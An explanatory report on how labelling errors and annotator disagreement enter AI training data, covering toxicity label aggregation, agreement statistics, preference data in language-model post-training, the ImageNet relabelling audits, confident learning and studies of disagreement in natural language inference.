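# How Labelling Errors and Annotator Disagreement Shape the Values of AI Models

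## Labels, training and what is meant by a model's values

AI systems learn much of what they do from labels. A label is the category, score or choice that an annotator attaches to an item, such as "cat" for a photograph, "toxic" for an online comment, or "better" for one of two chatbot answers. The annotator may be a paid worker, an expert or another model. Some labels are mistakes, while others reflect disagreement, since two careful people can label the same item differently and informed people dispute the boundaries of categories such as "toxic" or "harmless". Researchers long treated both mainly as a problem of accuracy. Language models now answer moral and political questions for a very large public, which raises the possibility that errors and disagreements in the labels also shape a model's lasting tendencies, including those people call its values.

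### From five ratings to one label

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five of them rated a tweet calling someone "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two chose "very toxic", one "moderately toxic" and one "slightly toxic", and the fifth did not find it toxic at all.

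A classifier that sorts comments into toxic and not toxic needs one label per comment, so someone has to merge the five ratings. Kumar and colleagues count "moderately toxic" and above as toxic, which makes the vote three to two. Under a majority rule, the tweet enters the training data as "toxic", without the two dissenting ratings. The result is called an aggregated label, and it depends on the rule as well as on the raters. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) describes two alternatives to majority rule. One counts an item as toxic if any annotator does, and the other only if all of them do. The same five ratings make the tweet toxic under the first rule and not toxic under the second.

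Aggregation rules can also produce labels that most annotators did not choose. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) uses Wikipedia comments with about ten annotations each, on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy" with "neither" in the middle. A comment counts as toxic if more than two annotators chose a toxic rating and they outnumber those who chose a healthy one. Three votes for toxic, two for healthy and five for neither therefore produce the label "toxic", although seven of the ten annotators did not rate the comment toxic.

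Aggregation also changes how common a label is. In the data behind *Venire* (2024), a tool for content moderators, each comment has five ratings. Raters labelled comments toxic 29% of the time, but the majority vote was toxic for only 21% of comments, because many toxic ratings were minority votes.

Close splits are common, at least in datasets that researchers build to study them. For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. Annotators split three to two on about 28% of the tweets, even after the team excluded careless workers. Only 15% of the comments in Kumar and colleagues' dataset received five identical ratings. Both teams oversampled comments likely to divide people, so neither figure describes ordinary online text. Annotators still disagree in newer datasets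 such as *ToxiREX* (2026), where they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments before corrections, depending on the question.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages of agreement can mislead. Two people who scatter labels at random will still agree some of the time, and if both call nearly everything harmless they will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, is

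$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the label "toxic" at their own overall rate but ignored the comments. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and agree on 80.

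| | Each marks 50 toxic | Each marks 10 toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "toxic" | 40 | 0 |
| Both choose "not toxic" | 40 | 80 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement $p_e$ | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 comments. If each marks half the comments toxic, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If each marks only ten toxic, the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. This is slightly higher than the observed 0.80, so kappa is negative, at about −0.11.

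Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is very common, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a negative kappa that arises, as here, when all the agreement is in one cell of the table. "Paradox" seems a little misleading in this example, because the two annotators labelled twenty different comments as toxic and agreed on none of them. That should worry anyone who plans to build a toxicity filter from their labels. The example does show that kappa should not be interpreted without the base rate. With ten toxic labels each, the annotators would have to agree on about 93 comments in 100 to reach the kappa of 0.6 that they reached before by agreeing on 80.

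Published agreement figures for toxicity are middling to low. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects several. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of annotators, was 0.5 for toxicity in Wikipedia comments and 0.38 for hate speech among researchers who already knew the definition. Fleiss' kappa, another version for several annotators, was 0.25 for tweets rated on a four-point toxicity scale. None of these statistics measures correctness, since annotators who misread a comment in the same way still agree.

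### Where labels enter a language model

Developers train a language model in two phases, both of which use labels. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, mostly web pages. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant.

Developers filter pretraining text without having people rate every page, and some of the filters are trained on labels. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its builders trained two small classifiers, for "hate" and "NSFW" content, on Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public set of labelled comments. They ran both on sentences from the web and deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, while 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. Small test models generally did better with the stricter threshold, but the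 builders chose the looser one because they needed the text. A label on one comment can therefore help decide whether a quite different sentence reaches the model, and the size of the effect depends on a threshold chosen by the builders, not the annotators.

Annotators' judgements can also reach a filter less directly. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a toxicity classifier trained on 320,000 comments from two Jigsaw datasets, with the stated aim of matching Perspective API, Jigsaw's own toxicity scorer. Some filters involve no judgement of individual pages. The quality classifier for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models with a fully public training recipe, was trained on documents labelled only by their source, with existing collections of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones.

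Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The label at this stage is someone's decision that an answer is worth copying. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, has 2.1 million examples for this stage, followed by about 150,000 preference pairs. Roughly 300,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot.

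A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. In the classic method, engineers train a reward model on these pairs to score any answer. They then train the language model itself, called the policy, to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. The weight of that penalty is β (beta); a smaller β lets the reward change the policy more. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

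The label on a pair of answers carries less information than it appears to. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often express a preference on a graded scale, for instance eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers then reduce it to a binary signal before training the reward model. A narrow preference and an overwhelming one therefore become the same label. "Chosen" also means only that an answer was better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

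Often no person compares the answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs follow a simple heuristic, with the chosen answer coming from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 models. The size heuristic has some support, since the larger model averages 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1 on a set of knowledge, reasoning and coding tests in *Olmo 3*. But those tests give no reason to think that size is an equally good guide to the better answer on topics such as abortion or euthanasia.

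The last stage of the Olmo 3 recipe is reinforcement learning against automatic checks. A program compares a mathematical answer with the reference, or runs the model's code. General conversation has no such program, so another language model scores the answer between 0 and 1. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 are general conversation. The team also dropped the penalty for departing from the starting model at this stage.

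The largest commercial developers publish much less. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and classification among its methods for filtering training data. It also states that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. So human labels are still part of the process, but Anthropic does not intend them to be the only source of the model's values.

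### Model values as measured behaviour

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts. In this report, a model's values are its dispositions on questions that call for a judgement of what is good, right or acceptable. "Should we stop immigration?" calls for such a judgement, but "What is the current immigration rate?" does not. This definition describes only a model's behaviour, so it applies whether or not the model believes or feels anything.

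Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turn this into a measurement. They started from 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, and distilled them into 550 questions, fifty on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model under test answers each question five times. GPT-4o then reads each answer and assigns a probability to three stances towards the topic: support, neutral and oppose. Averaging over the answers and questions gives the model's value on the topic,

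$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big], \qquad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

where $\theta$ is the model, $T$ the topic, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $s$ a stance. A result of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on immigration would mean that the model's answers support it with an average probability of 60%. Bhatia and colleagues track how this distribution moves during training.

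The measure is useful because it gives a number that researchers can compare before and after a change in the data, but it leaves out a lot. An average of half support and half oppose could come from a model that answers the same question differently each time, or from one that answers each question consistently but changes its stance with the wording. Only the second model has much of a disposition, and the average does not distinguish them. "Neutral" covers both balanced discussion and near-refusal. The answers are short replies to single questions, so they are weak evidence about long conversations or about what a model does when it can act. Sorting answers into support, neutral and oppose also suits political controversies better than habits such as flattery.

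GPT-4o is also acting as an annotator, so its stance judgements are labels with their own error rate. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement. That is good enough to detect a large shift in stance, but to interpret a shift of a few points, one would want to know whether the disagreements lean in one direction.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that faulty labels shape the values of AI models needs all of the following.

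1. Labels often depart from what they should record.
2. The departures are systematic: they follow some feature of the item, the annotator or the task.
3. Training preserves them.
4. They generalise into dispositions, so that they affect answers to prompts unlike the labelled items.
5. The preference data used for alignment shares the pattern found in older datasets.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the phrase "what they should record". Strictly speaking, a label error is a label that doesn't fit the dataset's own definitions when someone applies them carefully. The "toxic" label on the tweet about the weirdo making memes may not be an error in this sense. But if the label should record how people disagree about the tweet, "toxic" alone records that poorly. The labels on the Olmo 3 pairs accurately record which model wrote which answer, but they may still be wrong about which answer is better.

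Premise 2 matters because random errors tend to cancel out. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of comments, independently of one another, their majority label is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five mislabel the same comments for the same reason, the majority label is wrong 20% of the time, and hiring more annotators of the same kind will not help.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. A filter could reproduce its annotators' mistakes exactly, and wrongly delete millions of sentences, without changing the resulting chatbot's stance on anything. The older evidence may not carry over to premise 5, because researchers measured many of the known faults on images and online comments. A pair labelled by model size involves no tired or hurried annotator, but it may have other kinds of faults.

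Even if all five premises hold, the effect could be small compared with other influences on a model, such as the pretraining text or a developer's choice of example answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did most to set the stances they measured, and that standard preference pairs changed them little. If that holds generally, decisions about which answers a model should imitate may influence its values more than other labels do, though people may rarely think of these decisions as labels.

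## Wrong labels: what counts as an error and how common errors are

Most research on label errors has worked with images. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 50 recent papers on the subject, fewer than 15 of which used text. Much of this work concerns ImageNet-1k, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes such as "pier" and "tabby cat". It has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images, and researchers usually test their models on the validation images.

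*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how ImageNet got its labels. Software gathered photographs from sites such as Flickr and gave each a candidate label based on the accompanying text. Crowd workers then saw each photograph, a definition from the lexical database WordNet and a link to Wikipedia, and decided whether the object was present. They could reject a label but not suggest a better one.

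### Four kinds of wrong label

One validation image is labelled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, a slip that anyone who looks twice can correct. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call this an obvious error.

Some labels are wrong because the annotators lacked expertise. One image labelled "Saharan horned viper" actually shows a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake. The two snakes evolved separately but look almost identical to non-experts, so a second look wouldn't have helped. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Annotators probably lacked expertise often, since more than a quarter of ImageNet-1k consists of wild animals, yet according to *Bugs in the Data* (2022) its makers consulted no wildlife experts.

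Another photograph is correctly labelled "computer mouse", but it also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. The dataset allows only one label per image even when several fit, so a test that accepts only "computer mouse" will count "desk" as a mistake.

The class "tiger cat" is badly defined. WordNet describes it as "a cat having a striped coat", while "tabby cat", a separate class, has a coat "mottled with black". Many striped house cats fit both descriptions. The images under "tiger cat" also include South American wild cats, which share the name in everyday English, and many tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran a general image classifier on the training images in this class, it labelled 57% of them "tabby cat", 24% "tiger" and only 7% "tiger cat".

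By the dataset's own definitions, the pier and the viper are label errors and the mouse is not. A tiger under "tiger cat" is an error too, but for many house cats there is no answer. The definitions can even produce absurd results. According to WordNet, a "sunglass" is a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's "sunglass" class contains sunglasses, which already have a class of their own. Strictly speaking, then, nearly the whole class is wrong. (The larger ImageNet collection also had labels for people, where the dispute is about whether some of the categories should exist.)

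Goswami and colleagues use a simpler formal definition, in which every item has one true label and any other label is an error. This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't fit the photograph of the mouse, which has no single true label. A correct label can also become wrong when definitions change. They give the example of sepsis, whose medical definition has changed so often that many labels in older datasets no longer match it.

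### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers use software to flag the ones that may be wrong. One common method, confident learning, needs only the existing labels and a classifier trained on them. In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed it from earlier techniques.

Suppose a dataset has 100 images with the label "dog" and 100 with the label "fox", and some of the labels are wrong.

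1. Divide the images into four parts. Train a classifier on three of them, and use it to estimate the probability of "dog" and "fox" for each image in the fourth. Repeat this until every image has probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each class $j$, average the probability of $j$ over the images $X_j$ that carry that label. The average is the threshold for the class:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

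3. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". Count an image as a dog if its probability of "dog" is at least 0.8, and as a fox if its probability of "fox" is at least 0.6. If an image passes both thresholds, use the more probable class. If it passes neither, leave it out.
4. Scale up the counts for each label so that they add up to 100 again.

| Given label | Counted as dog | Counted as fox | Left out | Dogs after scaling | Foxes after scaling |
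|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 76 | 4 | 20 | 95 | 5 |
| Fox | 15 | 60 | 25 | 20 | 80 |

The estimate is therefore 25 wrong labels out of 200, including 20 dogs labelled "fox". To find individual errors, reviewers can start with the images where the probability of another class exceeds that of the given label by the most.

The thresholds correct for a classifier that tends to give some classes higher probabilities than others. An image labelled "fox" with a 0.7 probability of "dog" doesn't count as an error here, even though "dog" is the more likely class. This classifier gives dogs high probabilities in general, so 0.7 is weak evidence.

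The method assumes that each image has one true class, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class. Neither assumption is quite right for ImageNet. I think a more serious weakness is that the classifier learns from the labels it is supposed to check. If annotators had called nearly every sidewinder a horned viper, the classifier would have learned to do the same, and the counts would not reveal the errors.

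The most common apparent error in ImageNet's training set was labelling what looked like a "missile" as a "projectile", which happened with 645 images. Another 539 images were labelled "tub" but looked like "bathtub", and 417 had the label of one of two classes called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, but looked like the other. These errors cluster where the class list is confusing, whereas random errors would be spread across the 999,000 possible pairs of classes. The errors are therefore systematic, as premise 2 requires.

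### The 2021 audit

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular test sets: six of images, three of text and one of sounds. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample of flagged items was reviewed. Each worker chose the given label, the classifier's alternative, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label.

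On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items. The error rate was therefore at least 3.3% on average, and it ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a huge set of quick doodles. For ImageNet's validation set it was about 6%, or 2,916 images.

Fewer than half of the 2,916 images counted as errors had a correction that most of the five workers agreed on. A majority preferred the classifier's alternative label for 1,428 images, said both labels fitted for 597, and said neither did for 293. There was no majority for the other 598.

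The audit also missed errors that the software had not flagged. To see how many, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Because about nine in ten ImageNet images were unflagged, these findings raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. But both labels fitted many of the problem images. Without those images, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

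### The 2026 reannotation

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and published the results in August 2026. They trained seven annotators, who worked on groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, the annotators studied its images and wrote working definitions, because the class names were often misleading. They then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and gave it all the classes that applied. Two models suggested objects the annotators might have missed. At publication, the annotators were still rechecking their work in a second pass, using suggestions from multimodal language models, which handle both images and text.

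About 12% of the original labels were wrong. The published counts imply that this group consists of 4,150 images that show some ImageNet object but not the labelled one, and 1,886 (3.8% of all images) that show no ImageNet object. Several labels were valid for 33.3% of the images. The original label was one of the valid ones for 15,279 of these 16,666 images, so most of them are not errors.

The new labels have errors too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers an earlier stage of the project, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked annotators to reconsider difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports 2,597 images with no valid class, not 1,886, perhaps because the annotations were still changing.

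*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new annotations with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling. The two agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right. ReaL implies that 15.7% of the labels are wrong, while the new annotations imply 11.1% once Guo leaves out the images annotators were unsure about. It seems safer to say that between a tenth and a sixth of the labels are wrong than to rely on exactly 12%.

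### Why the estimates changed

The photographs and their original labels stayed the same throughout, but researchers searched more widely and changed what they counted.

| What counts as a wrong label | Share of validation images | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the image and most crowd workers do not choose the label | 6% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Experts do not choose the label as the only right answer | Nearly 20% | Northcutt and colleagues |
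| No noticeable object belongs to the labelled class | About 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| The label is not the image's only valid class | About 43% | Counts from Volkov and colleagues |

The 12% figure is the closest to a strict error rate. The 43% figure includes correct labels, such as "computer mouse", so it measures how poorly the single-label format suits the photographs.

The share of images with several valid labels also depends on how hard annotators look. In earlier relabellings it was between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. They dropped that rule because the results varied with each annotator's persistence, but they say the rule helps explain their higher figure of 33.3%.

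### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Several newer test sets use ImageNet's classes with different images, such as sketches or unusually difficult photographs. To estimate their error rates, Volkov and colleagues took the images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, agreed, and counted how often the models' answer conflicted with the label. On ImageNet with the new labels, this happened for 2–5% of the images, depending on the classes. On six newer test sets, it happened for 5–15%, which is 1.7 to 5.8 times as often.

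The whole difference can be put down to wrong labels only if the models are equally reliable on both kinds of image. That condition is doubtful for ImageNet-A, the test set with the ratio of 5.8, because its builders chose photographs that an earlier classifier had got wrong. Newer models may also share mistakes on such images. Guo had one person label 200 of them without seeing any model's answer. The person could decide on 140, and 10% of those had a wrong label, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. This is a small check, but it suggests that the ratio of 5.8 greatly overstates the difference in label errors.

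Guo also shows how a derived test set can have a higher error rate than its source. Builders often make a test harder by keeping the images that models fail. A model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, so this method also collects mislabelled images. Among the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one comparison got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. ImageNet-Hard was built this way. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those that Guo could check, none of the accepted answers is correct.

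### Which models gain from corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues also scored ten models against both the old and the new labels, leaving out images with no valid class. The last column shows each model's gain as a share of its original errors.

| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels | Gain in points | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1% |
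| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 | 7% |
| SigLIP | Trained on images with text | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | General multimodal | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 | General multimodal | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL | General multimodal | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 21% |

One explanation is that the models trained on ImageNet had learned its mistakes, so correcting the labels lost them about as many points as it gained them. The published figures partly support this. EVA-02 matches the old label on about 43,940 images. Under the new labels, it correctly classifies 42,570 of the images whose old label was right, so at most 42,570 of the matches can be with correct labels. It must therefore repeat the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled images that have a valid class, or about a third.

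Some of that would happen anyway, since wrong labels often name a class that looks similar to the right one. But that similarity alone doesn't easily explain why the models' ranking reverses. On mislabelled images with one valid class, EVA-02 is right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. Where the old label was the only valid one, EVA-02 is right 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 81%.

SigLIP starts well ahead of GPT-5.4 yet corrects a similar share of its errors, so weaker models' greater room to improve does not fully explain the gains. The answer format also seems to matter little. In the earlier study by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o gained 6 to 7 points whether or not it saw the list of classes.

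More lenient scoring explains part of the difference. GPT-5.4 gains about 2,450 images but gets only about 1,830 of the mislabelled ones right, so at least a quarter of its gain must come from images whose old label was correct, where it named another object that was also there. A model trained on ImageNet has more practice at guessing which of several objects the label refers to, which is knowledge of a convention rather than a learned mistake. The new labels may also favour models trained on images with text, because the annotators saw suggestions from a model of that kind.

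The 2021 audit found a larger reversal among 34 models trained on ImageNet. On the 1,428 images with an agreed correction, NASNet fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may fit systematic errors more closely, but they leave the cause open. Developers may also have tuned the larger models to the validation set, including its errors. The comparison also favours ResNet-18, because the proposed corrections came from its close relative ResNet-50. Models trained on ImageNet probably learned some of its mistakes, but the gap between 0.05 points and 6 points is a poor measure of how many.

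### Error rates in text datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, examined four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They took 160 examples from each and had four language models relabel them. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing that answer or the label.

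| Dataset | Task | Wrong labels in the sample | Lower bound for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | Summarisation | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one BEGIN example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the dataset labels the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with the source. The true error rates may be higher than those in the table, since nobody rechecked labels that the models agreed with. These tasks are relatively easy to audit because a reader can compare the two texts. Most prompts in preference data have no reference text to check against, so error rates for that data need separate estimates.

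The text datasets in the 2021 audit had lower rates: 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. But the IMDB figure includes many reviews on which people disagreed. Of the 725 reviews counted as errors, a majority of the five workers chose the opposite label for only 173. No answer got a majority for the other 552.

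## Annotator disagreement: mistake, ambiguity or difference of view

A split vote on one of the IMDB film reviews can happen in three ways. Someone may have made a mistake, for instance by skimming the review or clicking the wrong button. The review may be ambiguous, so that a careful reader could defend more than one label. Or the workers may have understood it the same way but disagreed about how much praise makes a review positive. The votes alone do not show which of these happened.

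Much of the research on why annotators disagree uses natural language inference, a task in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). This leaves less room for taste than judging a film review, so persistent disagreement is more surprising.

### Noise or information

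Developers usually want annotators to apply a definition, and an annotator who misapplies it has made a mistake. Many crowd workers are also careless. When Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) recruited people for an inference task in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, about 40% of candidates failed an entry test of five easy examples. If mistakes are independent, a majority vote removes most of them, whereas keeping every label preserves them all. A filter must also either keep or delete each sentence, however divided people are about it. These are good reasons to treat disagreement as noise, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that "disagreement removal" is a widespread practice.

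The opposing view is called "human label variation" or "perspectivism". Its supporters point out that noise should be unpredictable, but a new group of annotators often reproduces the same split. In that case the split reflects how people read the item, and a single label misrepresents it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for preserving variation as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German), because a single consensus label can hide the variety of human values.

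The dispute over how to interpret annotator disagreement is partly about what a label is for. In the early days of the inference task, some researchers wanted precise rules about which inferences count, and others wanted untrained people to judge as they would in daily life. Under precise rules, at least one side of a split vote has usually made an error, but if the aim is to record everyday judgement, the split is the correct result. Researchers have tested whether splits recur.

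### Asking more people

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took sentence pairs from five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who rated it on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs had an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement is noise around one true answer, the ratings should form a single hump, which may be wide for a difficult pair. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two humps. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the ten. The mixture rarely did worse and sometimes did better. It contained a substantial second group for 20% of the pairs, but most pairs had one consensus. The 20% may be slightly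 low, because the filter for unreliable workers removed people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, and some of them may have been consistent dissenters.

Nie and colleagues built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 premise-hypothesis pairs on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. Some of the splits largely disappeared. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If 7% of people generally choose entailment here, a panel of five would produce a majority for it about three times in a thousand. Nie and colleagues took the closest votes from two sets of about 10,000 pairs each, so their selection was bound to include a few such chance results.

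Other splits remained. In one pair, a person is gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". The new annotators divided 50–50 between entailment and neutral.

The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs based on photo captions (SNLI) and 32% of those from a wider range of texts (MNLI). To test whether the new results were more stable, Nie and colleagues gave a sample to a second panel of 100 people. Its majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the caption pairs and 86% of the others, but matched the original five-person majority on only 78% and 66%. So a five-person vote on a close item is a poor guide even to what most people think, while the proportions in a large panel are fairly reproducible.

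### What a majority vote deletes

In another ChaosNLI pair, some men go for a drink, and there is a woman at the bar with "a fabulous face and figure". The hypothesis is that the men "didn't appreciate" her figure. Of 100 annotators, 56 chose contradiction and 44 neutral. The majority presumably thought the men shared the narrator's admiration, but the text does not describe their reaction, so there is a good case for neutral.

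No annotator chose entailment. If the 44 had clicked at random between the other two labels, about half of them would have chosen it. They are a consistent minority, but majority voting discards their answers and leaves a label identical to one from a unanimous vote.

Adding annotators makes this worse. If the population is split 56 to 44 in favour of "contradiction", a panel of five returns that label about 61% of the time and a panel of 100 about 87% of the time. Across a large dataset, larger panels would give more stable labels, but the minority reading would be the label on fewer items of this kind.

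### More context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when given more context, though context should reduce disagreement if it arises because an item leaves something out. They showed raters two single words, then sentences containing them, then a sentence with a full paragraph as its premise. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". But after they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled out picnicking and a smaller group still thought it left the matter open.

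Long texts also tire annotators, which could increase the variance in their ratings even when they interpret the text the same way. Fatigue has less effect on a measure of how far the ratings form separate groups. That measure rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only 0.22 for paragraphs, so some of the extra disagreement over paragraphs may come from fatigue.

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators judge each of 225 hypotheses against a caption and later against the photograph it described. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. This average is only weak evidence against the idea that missing information causes disagreement, because the annotators had been unanimous on 105 items when they saw the captions, and disagreement on those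 could only stay the same or rise. Among the 120 items that had divided them, disagreement fell for just over half. The photographs probably settled some questions and raised others.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, examined whether disagreement comes from the sentences themselves. Words such as "not", "few" and "most" change what follows from a sentence, so they might lead annotators to different answers. Across the 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs, such features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. Annotators can also disagree about much plainer sentences. When 100 annotators judged whether the statement that tourist offices "can be very helpful" implies that some are very unhelpful, 49 chose neutral, 26 contradiction and 25 entailment.

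### Asking annotators for reasons

Collecting more votes shows whether a split between annotators is stable, but a common misreading also produces a stable split. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore used a three-step procedure that asked annotators to justify their labels and later to reconsider them.

1. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI pairs. They could choose several labels for a pair, but had to write a one-sentence reason for each.
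2. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.
3. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason for it.

The annotators originally gave 878 different labels, or about 1.8 per pair. By this test, 129 of the labels (15%) were errors. Removing these left about 1.5 labels per pair and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. This eliminated at most about a third of the labels beyond the first on each pair, so most of the variation remained after annotators had corrected their own mistakes. Choi detected no difference in the share of errors between pairs with and without the logical words.

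Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs, or 37.6%. By their own definition of an error, only 129 labels are wrong, so at most 129 pairs (25.8%) contain one. The higher figure probably counts every pair with a rejected reason.

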